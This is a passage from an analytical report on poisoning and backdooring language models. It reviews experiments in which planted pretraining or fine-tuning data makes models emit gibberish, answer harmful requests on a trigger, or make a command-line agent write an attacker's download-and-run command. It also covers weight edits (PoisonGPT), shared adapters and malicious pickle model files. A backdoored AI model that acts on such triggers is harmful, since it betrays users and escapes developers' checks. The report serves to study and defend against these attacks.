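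Lambros and Wilson disclose most of the other limits. One person, whom they identify as the project author, reviewed all 1,200 reports, and they used those decisions both to calibrate the corrections and as the correct answers in the robustness test. The ranking's author also acted as its statistical reviewer. They call the work exploratory and say it still needs independent adjudication. In a separate check, they ran the same sorting on 46 incidents that another OWASP group had collected, and only 26% of the labels matched.

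Both of them also lead the list they were checking. Constantin (2026) notes in *The hardest AI security problems...* that Wilson is chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam, and advises readers to keep both roles in mind.

Others can redo much of the work because Lambros and Wilson published their code, the labels and all 1,200 of the reviewer's decisions. The text is available for 6,142 of the 6,639 labelled reports, enough for another team to reread and relabel those marked as poisoning or output handling. Tracing a report back to its source would be harder because the published records use internal numbers instead of the original database identifiers.

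## Controlled experiments on poisoned pretraining data

Public records don't show whether poisoning is rare or just hard to notice. Researchers who poison a model themselves avoid this problem because they know what went into the training data and what the trigger is. Since 2024, several teams have done this during pretraining, usually by mixing poisoned documents into a large collection of ordinary text and comparing the finished model with a clean one. These experiments can't show how often real attacks happen, but they give an idea of how much poisoned text an attacker would need.

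### The early assumption of a fixed percentage

Researchers at first expressed the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the tokens. They pretrained models with between 600 million and 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, so the attacker controlled 100 million. They then used clean data to turn each model into a chatbot through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and preference training, in which it learns from pairs of answers where one is better than the other.

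Three of the four attacks survived this treatment. The most reliable made a model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared, in some cases for every test prompt, while its answers without the trigger looked like those of a clean model. A second backdoor made the model repeat its prompt, which could reveal private instructions. The third attack taught models to prefer one product over a rival or to get a factual comparison wrong. It needed no trigger, so it could affect anyone who asked about that subject.

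The attack that failed aimed to stop models from refusing harmful requests, but safety training largely overrode it. The trigger still changed the models' replies, often into incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suspect their models had too little pretraining to learn such a complicated pattern.

They also tried smaller shares of poisoned data for the gibberish attack, and it still worked at 0.001%, or one token in 100,000.

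Zhang and colleagues considered 0.1% of the pretraining data a realistic share for an attacker to poison. They relied on an earlier estimate that someone could alter at least 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the pretraining data for OLMo, the open model family whose design they copied, so by that estimate an attacker could alter a little under 0.3% of the whole dataset.

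If attackers needed to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, they would need more poisoned text as datasets grew, so the size of modern training sets would offer some protection. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate of 11 trillion training tokens for a very large model, and 0.1% of that would be 11 billion tokens. The 2024 experiments could not settle whether attackers need a fixed percentage. Every model size was trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the percentage and amount of poisoned text always changed together.

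### 250 documents, from the smallest training set to the largest

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, designed an experiment that could distinguish between them. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for efficient use of computing power, so the largest model's training set was more than 20 times the size of the smallest model's.

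Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, which made eight pairings of model and dataset. Each pairing had versions with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents. They ran every version three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 training runs.

The planted behaviour was again gibberish after a trigger, which researchers can measure without first turning the model into a chatbot. Souly and colleagues used perplexity, which is roughly the inverse of the probability that a language model assigns to the average token. Random characters have higher perplexity than fluent prose. The researchers compared the model's output with and without the trigger on 300 test prompts. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised average perplexity by more than 50, since the text had visibly broken down by then. This measure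 is an average over prompts, not an attack success rate.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training.

A poisoned document had about 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, and its poisoning rate was therefore:

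420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens usually used to train the 600-million-weight model. If the attack's success depended on the percentage, the largest model would have needed more than 20 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest.

"Near-constant" slightly overstates the result, because Souly and colleagues tested only three quantities of poisoned documents. The results would have looked the same if one model had needed 110 documents and another 240. The experiment can't rule out a twofold difference between models, but it is strong evidence against a twentyfold one.

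Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the effect of extra clean text and help explain why it doesn't dilute the poison. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the attack was also about equally effective when they changed the amount of text and kept the model the same size. Another likely reason is that clean text hardly ever contains the trigger.

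Gibberish is an unusually crude behaviour, so the team repeated the test with a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. To save compute, they resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from its halfway point, with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had trained on the same number of poisoned samples had similar attack success rates, regardless of the poisoning rate.

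How the poisoned samples were spread through training made some difference. A model trains on text in batches, and the training program adjusts the weights after each batch. When Souly and colleagues packed more poisoned samples into a batch, the model needed more of them overall, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate adjustments. In another test, four batches made up entirely of poisoned samples produced a strong effect whether Pythia was a quarter, half or nearly all of the way through pretraining. Those four batches held about 4,100 samples, far more than 250. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one behaviour and one way of spreading the documents.

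### Fine-tuning and fading

When Souly and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning data, the number of poisoned examples again mattered most. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion weights, so that it refused harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack required.

They fitted an equation to these results, in which *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* the number of poisoned examples:

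attack success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*β*)

According to this equation, an 80% success rate requires about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn against using it to predict results for much larger datasets, because other equations would fit the same points. They found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. For the language-switching backdoor, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes.

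The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, affected the number of poisoned examples needed more than the amount of clean data did. In one series of runs with GPT-3.5 Turbo, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised that number from 20 to 90. An outside attacker would rarely know the learning rate.

Backdoors can also fade with further training on clean data. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text, the German backdoor slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had originally mixed in the poison, but they had too few cases to explain the differences. In the Llama experiments, a backdoor introduced at the start of fine-tuning had almost disappeared after 100,000 further clean examples.

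The team also imitated the training that developers use to make a model behave well. When they fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia on German questions with English answers, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples brought the rate below 30%. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive a realistic version of this later training, and they describe earlier findings on the question as inconclusive.

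### An agent that writes an attacker's command

A model that produces gibberish is a nuisance that users will notice. A command-line agent could do much more damage, because its software passes the model's text to a command shell. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned pretraining data alone could make such an agent write a command that downloads and runs a script from an attacker's server. The attacker could then change the script at any time without altering the model again.

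The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. All later training was clean and consisted of supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the models attempted command-line tasks and learned from the attempts that worked.

Hu and colleagues compared two types of trigger. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it, such as a support ticket or a log file. The other was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name. People at that company would type such paths at work, so the attacker would not need to plant anything once the agent was in use.

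The table shows how often the agent wrote the attacker's command after all the later training, as an average of three runs.

| Trigger | Weights | At least once in 32 tries | Per single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary file path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary file path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
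| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The 32-try figure needs some care. Hu and colleagues gave the model each prompt 32 times and counted the prompt as a success if the command appeared at least once. If every try had a constant 8% chance, the chance of at least one success would be:

1 − (1 − 0.08)^32 ≈ 93%

A rate of 93% could therefore describe an agent that goes wrong on only one try in twelve. With the ordinary path, the largest model went wrong on about half of its single tries. If that chance had been the same for every prompt, the model would have gone wrong at least once in 32 tries on practically all of them, but on about 7% it never did. The backdoor must have been much stronger on some prompts than on others.

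Success with the rare string was also uneven across prompts. If every try had a 1.8% chance of success, about 44% of prompts would produce at least one success, but only 10.5% did. On those prompts, the command appeared in roughly one try in six.

Hu and colleagues prefer the 32-try rate because an attacker benefits from many users and many attempts. A programmer at the furniture shop who gives the agent one job would care more about the single-try rate. Both rates are alarming for the largest model on the ordinary path.

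Hu and colleagues measured both figures by searching the model's text for the command, so neither counts completed break-ins. Another language model judged that 98.5% of the commands from the ordinary-path tests would have worked as written. Whether a command does harm depends on the software around the model. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents with few privileges and checking risky commands before executing them, which is also the remedy for improper output handling.

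Ordinary testing would have missed the backdoor. On a standard set of command-line requests, the poisoned models never wrote the command after the later training. On the rare-string tasks without the trigger, they wrote it in at most 0.06% of tries. They also scored about as well as a clean model on tests of capability. The 4-billion-parameter poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After the later training, the poisoned models chose the right first word of a command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model.

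The two triggers were tested on different tasks, which weakens the comparison between them. The ordinary paths appeared in requests to set up a machine, where downloading a script is natural. For the rare string, Hu and colleagues deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything. Some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from the type of request. Their controls also don't include setup requests with another company's path. A clean model never wrote the command on any of the prompts, so the poison was certainly responsible, but it is less certain that the company's name alone triggered the command.

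The results also varied between runs. With the ordinary path, the three models with 1.7 billion weights ranged from 24% to 84% on the 32-try measure, although they differed only in their random seed. The table gives results for the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document. The other kind never averaged more than 3.2% after the later training, so the documents' design mattered as much as their quantity.

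### Why later training removes some backdoors and leaves others

The agent backdoor persisted through later training. With the ordinary path and the largest model, the 32-try rate rose from 30% after pretraining to 92% after supervised fine-tuning, and the two remaining stages hardly changed it. Hu and colleagues explain that the model had to learn the conversation format before it could act on the trigger. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could have underestimated the danger, even knowing the trigger.

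This seems to conflict with the result for the German backdoor, which brief fine-tuning almost eliminated. The difference may lie in what the later training taught. Souly and colleagues trained their model to answer in English even to questions in German, which directly opposes the planted behaviour. Safety training similarly opposed Zhang and colleagues' attack on refusals, which also failed. But ordinary command-line training examples don't correct a false association between one company's file paths and one command.

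This explanation fits the experiments, but none of them tested it directly, and they used different models and different amounts of later training. If it is right, developers can't assume that general fine-tuning will remove a planted behaviour, and they could train against that behaviour only if they had some idea of what it was. Experiments that plant backdoors during fine-tuning offer more evidence on how well such behaviour lasts.

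### Comparing the two budgets

Headlines about "250 documents" and "92% success" come from experiments that used very different amounts of poisoned data. The main test by Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million tokens. That is about 240 times the 420,000 tokens that were enough to make a model produce gibberish.

Hu and colleagues also tried lower rates. The lowest they report for their main series was 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 2025 budget. With the rare string as the trigger, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts, and on none without the trigger. The rate per try was 0.07%, or about one in 1,400, so the backdoor was present but an attacker could not have relied on it.

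Those 500,000 tokens made up 2,500 documents of about 200 tokens each. Hu and colleagues also trained models of all three sizes with 250 of these documents, and none of the models wrote the command after the later training. So 250 documents are not enough for every backdoor. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because 250 of these short documents contain only about 50,000 tokens and the behaviour is harder to learn.

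Can the agent experiments help decide between a number and a percentage? Three of the low-rate runs used 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, with different amounts of clean text:

| Weights | Training tokens | Poisoning rate | At least once in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

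The three results don't match what either explanation predicts. If only the number of poisoned documents mattered, the results should have been similar or risen with model size. The backdoor should have been strongest in the smallest model, which had the highest poisoning rate, if only the percentage mattered. But each row is a single run, and the main experiment showed how much single runs can differ, so these figures are probably too noisy to support either explanation. It is still unclear whether the number or the percentage matters for a behaviour this complicated.

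### General damage and false medical claims

How much poisoning worsens a model's general performance does seem to depend on the percentage of pretraining data that is poisoned. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted part of the pretraining data and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The damage approximately followed a power law, *Cε*^*a*, where *ε* is the poisoning rate and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results. Under such a law, doubling the poisoning rate multiplies the damage by 2^*a*. *C* and *a* changed with model size and training length, so the law gives no single safe percentage.

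Planted falsehoods are narrower than general damage because they affect one subject, and unlike a backdoor, they need no trigger. The clean data may also contain true statements about that subject. A larger dataset would presumably contain more of these statements, so it might dilute a false claim even though it cannot dilute a rare trigger in the same way.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the training tokens in the Pile, a popular dataset, with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. A later review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, reports a 4.8% increase in harmful answers. That effect is small compared with a backdoor that works on half of all tries, but it could reach any patient or doctor who asked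 about the subject.

Alber and colleagues found that the poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the open benchmarks that researchers routinely use for medical models. This is probably because the benchmarks cover a wide range of knowledge, so few of their questions would touch the poisoned claims. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* sensibly concludes that developers should not treat benchmark scores as their main evidence of safety.

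Alber and colleagues proposed screening the model's answers instead. Their method compares medical statements in an answer with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre whose researchers led the work, the screening ran almost in real time and does not depend on which model wrote the answer.

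The study also reports an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines precision with recall, which here is the 91.9%:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Solving for precision gives about 80%, so about one alarm in five was false. In a hospital, the share would probably be higher, because harmful answers should be rarer there than in a test of deliberately poisoned models.

Screening of this kind depends on a trustworthy reference. Medicine has large databases of established facts, and the furniture shop has a written return policy that it could check answers against. Many other subjects have no comparable reference. The method also checks only what a model states, so it would not catch a malicious command.

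### How far the results carry

The largest model in any of these pretraining experiments had 13 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Within the tested range, larger models were no more resistant. The gibberish attack needed about the same number of documents at every size, and the agent backdoor became stronger as models grew. Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable, but they are extrapolating from three small sizes. After pretraining, developers now often add a stage of training on especially high-quality text, and none of these teams tested its effect.

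Suppose a developer trains on 11 trillion tokens, about 42 times as many as the largest training set in the 2025 study. If poisoning takes a fixed number of documents, an attacker would still need about 250. If it takes a fixed share of the training data, 0.00016%, the attacker would need about 10,600, which is harder but still feasible for somebody who can publish text automatically. The old assumption of 0.1% would require more than 6 million documents of the same length. So even if the number grows with the dataset, the gibberish result makes poisoning look much more practical than it did in 2024.

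A more serious gap is that all these experiments put the poisoned text straight into the training set. Developers first extract the text from web pages, remove duplicates and discard what looks like rubbish. If only one planted page in 20 survived these steps, an attacker who needed 250 documents in the training set would have to publish about 5,000. Gibberish seems especially likely to fail a quality filter, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They expect fluent text with false claims to pass more easily, and Hu and colleagues make the same argument for their own documents. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, follow planted text through extraction and filtering.

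The planted behaviours were also simple. In its account of the 2025 study, Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Hu and colleagues planted something more dangerous, but their model only had to reproduce one fixed command. They did not show that poisoned pretraining data could make an agent adapt its attack to the machine it runs on, or make a coding assistant write subtle security holes suited to each program. Such behaviour might need far more poisoned data, or a more capable model might learn it from surprisingly little.

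## Controlled experiments on poisoned fine-tuning data and altered weights

Anyone can publish a web page that a developer might collect for training, but poisoning a later stage of training takes more access. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways an attacker can do it: contributing training examples, editing the weights, publishing an add-on that other people combine with their own model, or uploading data to a company's fine-tuning service.

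Poisoned examples can make up a larger share of a fine-tuning dataset than of a pretraining dataset because there is far less clean data. The largest pretraining experiment used 260 billion tokens, whereas fine-tuning experiments between 2023 and 2026 typically used 5,000 to 50,000 examples. A contractor who wrote 100 examples could supply 2% of a 5,000-example dataset.

The furniture shop's old customer chats might make a dataset of about this size. But a customer controls only the questions, and the model learns to imitate the staff's answers. An outsider would have more influence if the shop also trained on customers' ratings of its replies.

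### Poisoned instructions and poisoned ratings

Instruction tuning fine-tunes a model on many tasks written as instructions, so that it learns to follow instructions in general. Developers have collected some of this data from the public. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested what a dishonest contributor could do. They fine-tuned models with up to 11 billion weights on ten datasets of about 500 examples each. The poisoned examples paired an ordinary name with a positive label, even when the text around it was negative.

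The researchers then gave the models negative texts containing that name, in thirteen tasks the models had not been trained on. Models with 3 and 11 billion weights labelled nearly all of these texts positive. As few as 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the data, could bias the models consistently, and accuracy on ordinary text did not fall. The error spread to new tasks because instruction tuning teaches a model to generalise.

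Ratings give an attacker less control. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which they prefer. The chatbot then trains to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a dishonest rater who adds a trigger to harmful requests and marks the more harmful answer as better.

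Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212 of them, cut the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer answer from about 75% to 44% when the trigger was present, which is worse than guessing. To corrupt the chatbot itself, Rando and Tramèr had to poison about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, and they call such rates "likely impractical". A rate of 3% was enough if the chatbot trained for twice as long, or if the rater concentrated on one harmful topic.

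Neither team tested whether a backdoor would survive further clean training. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) did. According to Hu and colleagues' summary, backdoors deliberately fine-tuned into models survived clean safety training. Later experiments have shown that survival depends on the backdoor, with some almost vanishing under further training and others barely changing.

### Ninety poisoned refusals

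Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, followed a backdoor from one training stage to the next. They used a Llama-3 model with 8 billion weights and Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion. They first trained each model on 20,000 general instruction examples and 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. To poison a refusal, they added a trigger to the request and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer.

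Poisoning 2% of the refusals (90 examples, or 0.37% of the whole dataset) produced an attack success rate above 90%, while the models still refused almost every harmful request without the trigger. Souly and colleagues also needed fewer than 100 poisoned examples to reach a success rate above 80% when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Sanderson and colleagues then trained the models on clean preference comparisons that Anthropic had published for teaching harmlessness. They tried both the reward-model method and a direct method that learns from the comparisons without a reward model. Both brought the attack success rate close to zero at every model size.

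Sanderson and colleagues conclude that preference training deactivates the backdoor but does not eliminate it. Their main evidence comes from runs in which they also poisoned the comparisons. With the reward-model method, poisoning 5% of the comparisons had almost no effect on its own, but in the larger models it worked if the refusals had also been poisoned.

This shows that poisoned preference training can preserve an earlier backdoor. It is weaker evidence about what remains after clean training, because those runs included no clean preference training. In another, more relevant experiment, they poisoned the refusals, applied clean preference training by the direct method, and then used the reward-model method with poisoned comparisons. The backdoor did not return. At least in that case, clean training may have removed most of it, so "deactivated" may be too pessimistic a description.

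Sanderson and colleagues warn that checking one stage at a time underestimates the danger. This seems right, but their comparison of attack budgets is misleading. In the smallest model, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the comparisons gave a 100% success rate, while poisoning 1.5% of the comparisons alone gave 92.8%. They treat these budgets as equal, although the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes.

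Rando and Tramèr used the same collection of comparisons, which contains about 42,500, judging by their figures. If Sanderson and colleagues used all of it, the combined attack needed about 450 poisoned items and the attack on comparisons alone needed about 640, so the combined attack was even more efficient than it appears from the percentages. A third attack, on 2% of the refusals and 0.5% of the comparisons, reached only 60.8%. Sanderson and colleagues say it had a "greater total budget", but by this count it used about 300 poisoned items, the fewest of the three.

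### Why preference training left another backdoor alone

Hu and colleagues got a very different result with agents whose pretraining data they had poisoned. Preference training hardly changed the attack success rate for their largest model when the trigger was the ordinary file path. Their preference comparisons came from the same Anthropic collection, so the choice of preference data cannot explain the difference by itself.

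Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied a case between poisoned fine-tuning data and altered weights, in which a developer unknowingly starts from a backdoored coding model and trains it to work as a software agent. Clean fine-tuning on programming tasks removed most of the backdoor, but the reinforcement learning that followed removed almost none of what remained.

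| Planted behaviour | Clean later training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests (Llama-3 and Qwen3) | Preference training | Over 90% | Near zero |
| Sending login details to an attacker (3, 7 and 30 billion weights) | Fine-tuning on programming tasks | 100% at all sizes | 8%, 20% and 7% |
| The same behaviour in the same models | Reinforcement learning, after the fine-tuning | 8%, 20% and 7% | 7%, 20% and 8% |
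| Running an attacker's script (4 billion weights) | Preference training | 92.0%, at least once in 32 tries | 91.3%, at least once in 32 tries |

Differences in how the teams measured success explain only a small part of the gap. Sanderson and colleagues judged answers to 250 test prompts. If a model had a 1% chance of misbehaving on each try, they would have seen two or three failures and reported a rate near zero, while the chance of at least one failure in 32 tries would be about 28%. But even on single tries, the largest model in the agent study wrote the attacker's command about half the time.

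The pretraining experiments suggested a more promising explanation, that later training removes a backdoor when that training opposes the planted behaviour. The comparisons favour harmless answers, so training on them directly opposes a backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests. It presumably teaches a model very little about setting up a machine, which is where the script backdoor appears.

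The results of Zhan and colleagues fit less well. Their clean programming tasks didn't contain the trigger or teach the model to protect login details, yet the backdoor lost most of its strength. Training that directly opposes a backdoor may help to remove it, but it doesn't seem to be necessary.

Some of the poisoned documents that Hu and colleagues used were sample conversations in which a model responded to the trigger, and others stated the connection between trigger and response as a fact in ordinary prose. The factual documents were far more effective. They think the model learned a pattern of response from the conversations, which later training on clean conversations could overwrite, but learned a belief from the factual documents, which nothing in the later training corrected.

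This would also explain why the other two backdoors faded, since both teams planted them with examples of the unwanted behaviour. However, the backdoor planted with sample conversations may have been weak from the start, in which case its low final rate doesn't show that it faded. The *Sleeper Agents* backdoors also count against this explanation, because they came from fine-tuning and still survived.

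The amount of poison also differed enormously. Hu and colleagues used 100 million poisoned tokens, while Sanderson and colleagues needed only 90 examples. None of these teams ran a fairer test, which would plant the same behaviour at equal strength through pretraining and through fine-tuning, then give both models the same later training.

The figures from Zhan and colleagues also warrant some caution. In a second test, which placed the trigger early in the task, the largest model's success rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but with only 100 test inputs this could easily be chance. The backdoored version of that model also solved only 6.7% of a standard set of software problems, compared with 33.7% for the clean version. A developer who compared these two scores would have known that something was wrong, but could not have identified the backdoor from them.

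### Removing a backdoor on purpose

A developer could also try to remove a backdoor deliberately, but would not know its trigger. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested an indirect method in 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B. The defender plants another backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping that this also removes the unknown backdoor.

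Planting the defender's known backdoor alone erased the original in about 56% of the experiments. In 15 others the original persisted, in 10 it weakened, and in 19 its trigger activated the defender's backdoor instead. Training the model to ignore the known trigger then removed most of what remained of the original, whose success rate fell below 5% in 35 of 40 tests.

Planting a known backdoor was less reliable when the model contained several hidden ones, erasing only about 36% of them. Huang and colleagues also examined the internal activity of one repaired model and found traces of the original trigger, although the model's behaviour had returned to normal. They tested only one model and one set of agent tasks, so it is too early to assume the method works generally.

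### One false fact in PoisonGPT

Someone who can edit the weights does not need to poison any training data. Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, is a technique for changing individual facts in a model. It makes a small change to one of the model's matrices, which are large tables of weights:

*W*′ = *W* + *uv*ᵀ

*W* is the original matrix, and *u* and *v* are lists of numbers. Roughly, *v* determines which subject activates the change, and *u* determines what the model then outputs about that subject. Other subjects should be largely unaffected.

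In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin demonstrated a possible attack by editing GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon. The edited model still answered other questions normally. Huynh and Hardouin work for Mithril Security, whose demonstration OWASP cites.

The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a standard benchmark, differed from the original's by only 0.1%. Huynh and Hardouin present this as evidence that benchmarks can hardly detect such an edit. But ToxiGen is about hateful language, so nobody should expect it to reveal a false claim about the moon. Their broader argument is sound, because no benchmark can cover every fact an attacker might change.

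Huynh and Hardouin uploaded the model to Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models. They used the name "EleuterAI", a misspelling of EleutherAI, the original model's developer. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the page carried a warning that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research, but it did not disclose the planted falsehood. Hugging Face disabled the model's repository after Huynh and Hardouin publicly admitted what they had done, so the episode does not show whether the site would have found the edit unaided.

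Mithril Security had a reason to make the threat look serious, because it was developing a tool to prove a model's provenance and its post invites readers to join the waiting list. But the demonstration is easy to check, since ROME is public and the post explains how to repeat the benchmark test.

### Weight editing since PoisonGPT

Weight editing may not work as well on newer models. Li and colleagues tested several attacks under the same conditions and found that weight edits that had succeeded on earlier models had less effect on modern open ones. Success varied between models and did not rise or fall steadily with model size.

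In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026), researchers gave a general-purpose language model another model's weights, a plain-language description of the behaviour they wanted, and limits on what it could edit. The language model planted backdoors in several types of neural network by changing their weights directly. The networks' performance on clean inputs stayed largely intact.

These findings do not necessarily conflict. An established editing method may suit the models it was designed for, while a language model may be able to adapt its edits to the network it is given. If so, attackers will need less expertise to alter weights, but they will still have to persuade someone to use the altered model.

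### Shared adapters and merged models

People who fine-tune a large model often share only an adapter, a small file of changes that users add to the original weights. A common type, called LoRA, changes a matrix much like the ROME equation does, but uses several pairs of lists instead of one. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix contains about 16.8 million weights. Sixteen pairs of lists contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many, so adapters take little computing power to make and are quick to download.

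Adapters are also convenient for attackers. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) explains that the publisher controls the training data and method, writes the description, and can test the adapter before releasing it. Users can inspect the weights but can't independently verify the training data, the training procedure or who made the adapter. The shop might download a well-known model from a laboratory it trusts and then add a stranger's adapter, which could change the model's behaviour as much as a tampered download would.

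Merging makes a model's provenance harder to trace. Users can permanently merge an adapter into a model, or combine the weights of several models, and publish the result as a single file. Checking that file requires a history of every model and adapter that went into it. Li and colleagues list surviving a merge and surviving further fine-tuning among attackers' possible goals.

### Feasible once the attacker has access

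These experiments show that small amounts of poisoned fine-tuning data can plant a backdoor, and that people can alter a model's weights without an obvious loss of quality. But the researchers gave the simulated attackers access that a real attack would need and might not get. Rando and Tramèr assumed that nobody checks the ratings. Sanderson and colleagues let the attacker replace training examples, and Zhan and colleagues started with a developer who had already chosen the backdoored model.

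Small datasets also make checking easier. Suppose a reviewer had read 245 randomly chosen examples from the 24,500 that Sanderson and colleagues used. The chance of seeing at least one of the 90 poisoned examples would have been:

1 − (1 − 90/24,500)^245 ≈ 59%

If the reviewer had read 245 of the 4,500 refusals instead, the chance would have been above 99%, and a harmful answer is easy to spot among refusals. But careful reading won't catch everything. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that some poisoned fine-tuning data survived all 11 data-level defences they tested.

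These results do not measure how often such attacks happen. A 90% attack success rate describes a model that researchers poisoned on purpose. PoisonGPT reached a public repository and has an entry in an incident database, but it was also a demonstration, carried out by a company. To estimate how common poisoning is, researchers would need a representative sample of real datasets and published models, and a reliable way to recognise backdoors in them.

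## Reported cases of tampered model files and poisoned web sources

Without such a sample, evidence from outside the laboratory comes from individual cases that someone happened to notice and report. These cases differ in whether they show that someone tampered with a file, a web page or a training run, that a model's behaviour changed as a result, or that anyone came to harm. A security company may find a malicious file that nobody ever opened, while an auditor may get false answers from a chatbot without knowing whether anyone tampered with the model.

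### Model files that run code when loaded

Loading a model file can run harmful code, even though the weights themselves are only numbers. Many developers save models with pickle, Python's standard way of saving objects. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding the object, and the computer carries them out as it reads the file. Whoever prepares the file can add instructions unrelated to the model, such as one that opens a connection to an outside server.

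Such code attacks the computer that loads the file. If a programmer at the furniture shop loaded such a file, the attacker might get passwords and customer records. Even so, the model's weights and answers could be identical to the original's. This is a different problem from model poisoning, although OWASP discussed the two together in 2025.

In early 2024 the software security company JFrog reported finding about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. The title of its post, *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, uses "backdoor" in the older sense of a hidden way into a computer. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, 95% of the flagged models used PyTorch, a popular toolkit whose files rely on pickle.

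JFrog writes that it counted only models with "real, harmful payloads" to reach its figure of 100, but says in the same post that most of the "malicious" code came from researchers or bug hunters showing that they could run something. One file only opened the calculator. JFrog later told a reporter that 10 of the models were "truly malicious", according to Ars Technica's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (2024).

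Even the model that worried JFrog most may have been an experiment. Its code would have given someone else full control of a user's computer, but it connected to an address on a South Korean research network. Another account, with a name similar to the first uploader's, uploaded a near copy with a warning not to download it. JFrog connected a decoy computer to the attacker's server, but received no commands before the connection closed a day later. Hugging Face blocked another model from the second account after users complained that it was dangerous. The tampering is certain, but JFrog describes no damage to these users, whom it considers victims, so harm remains unconfirmed.

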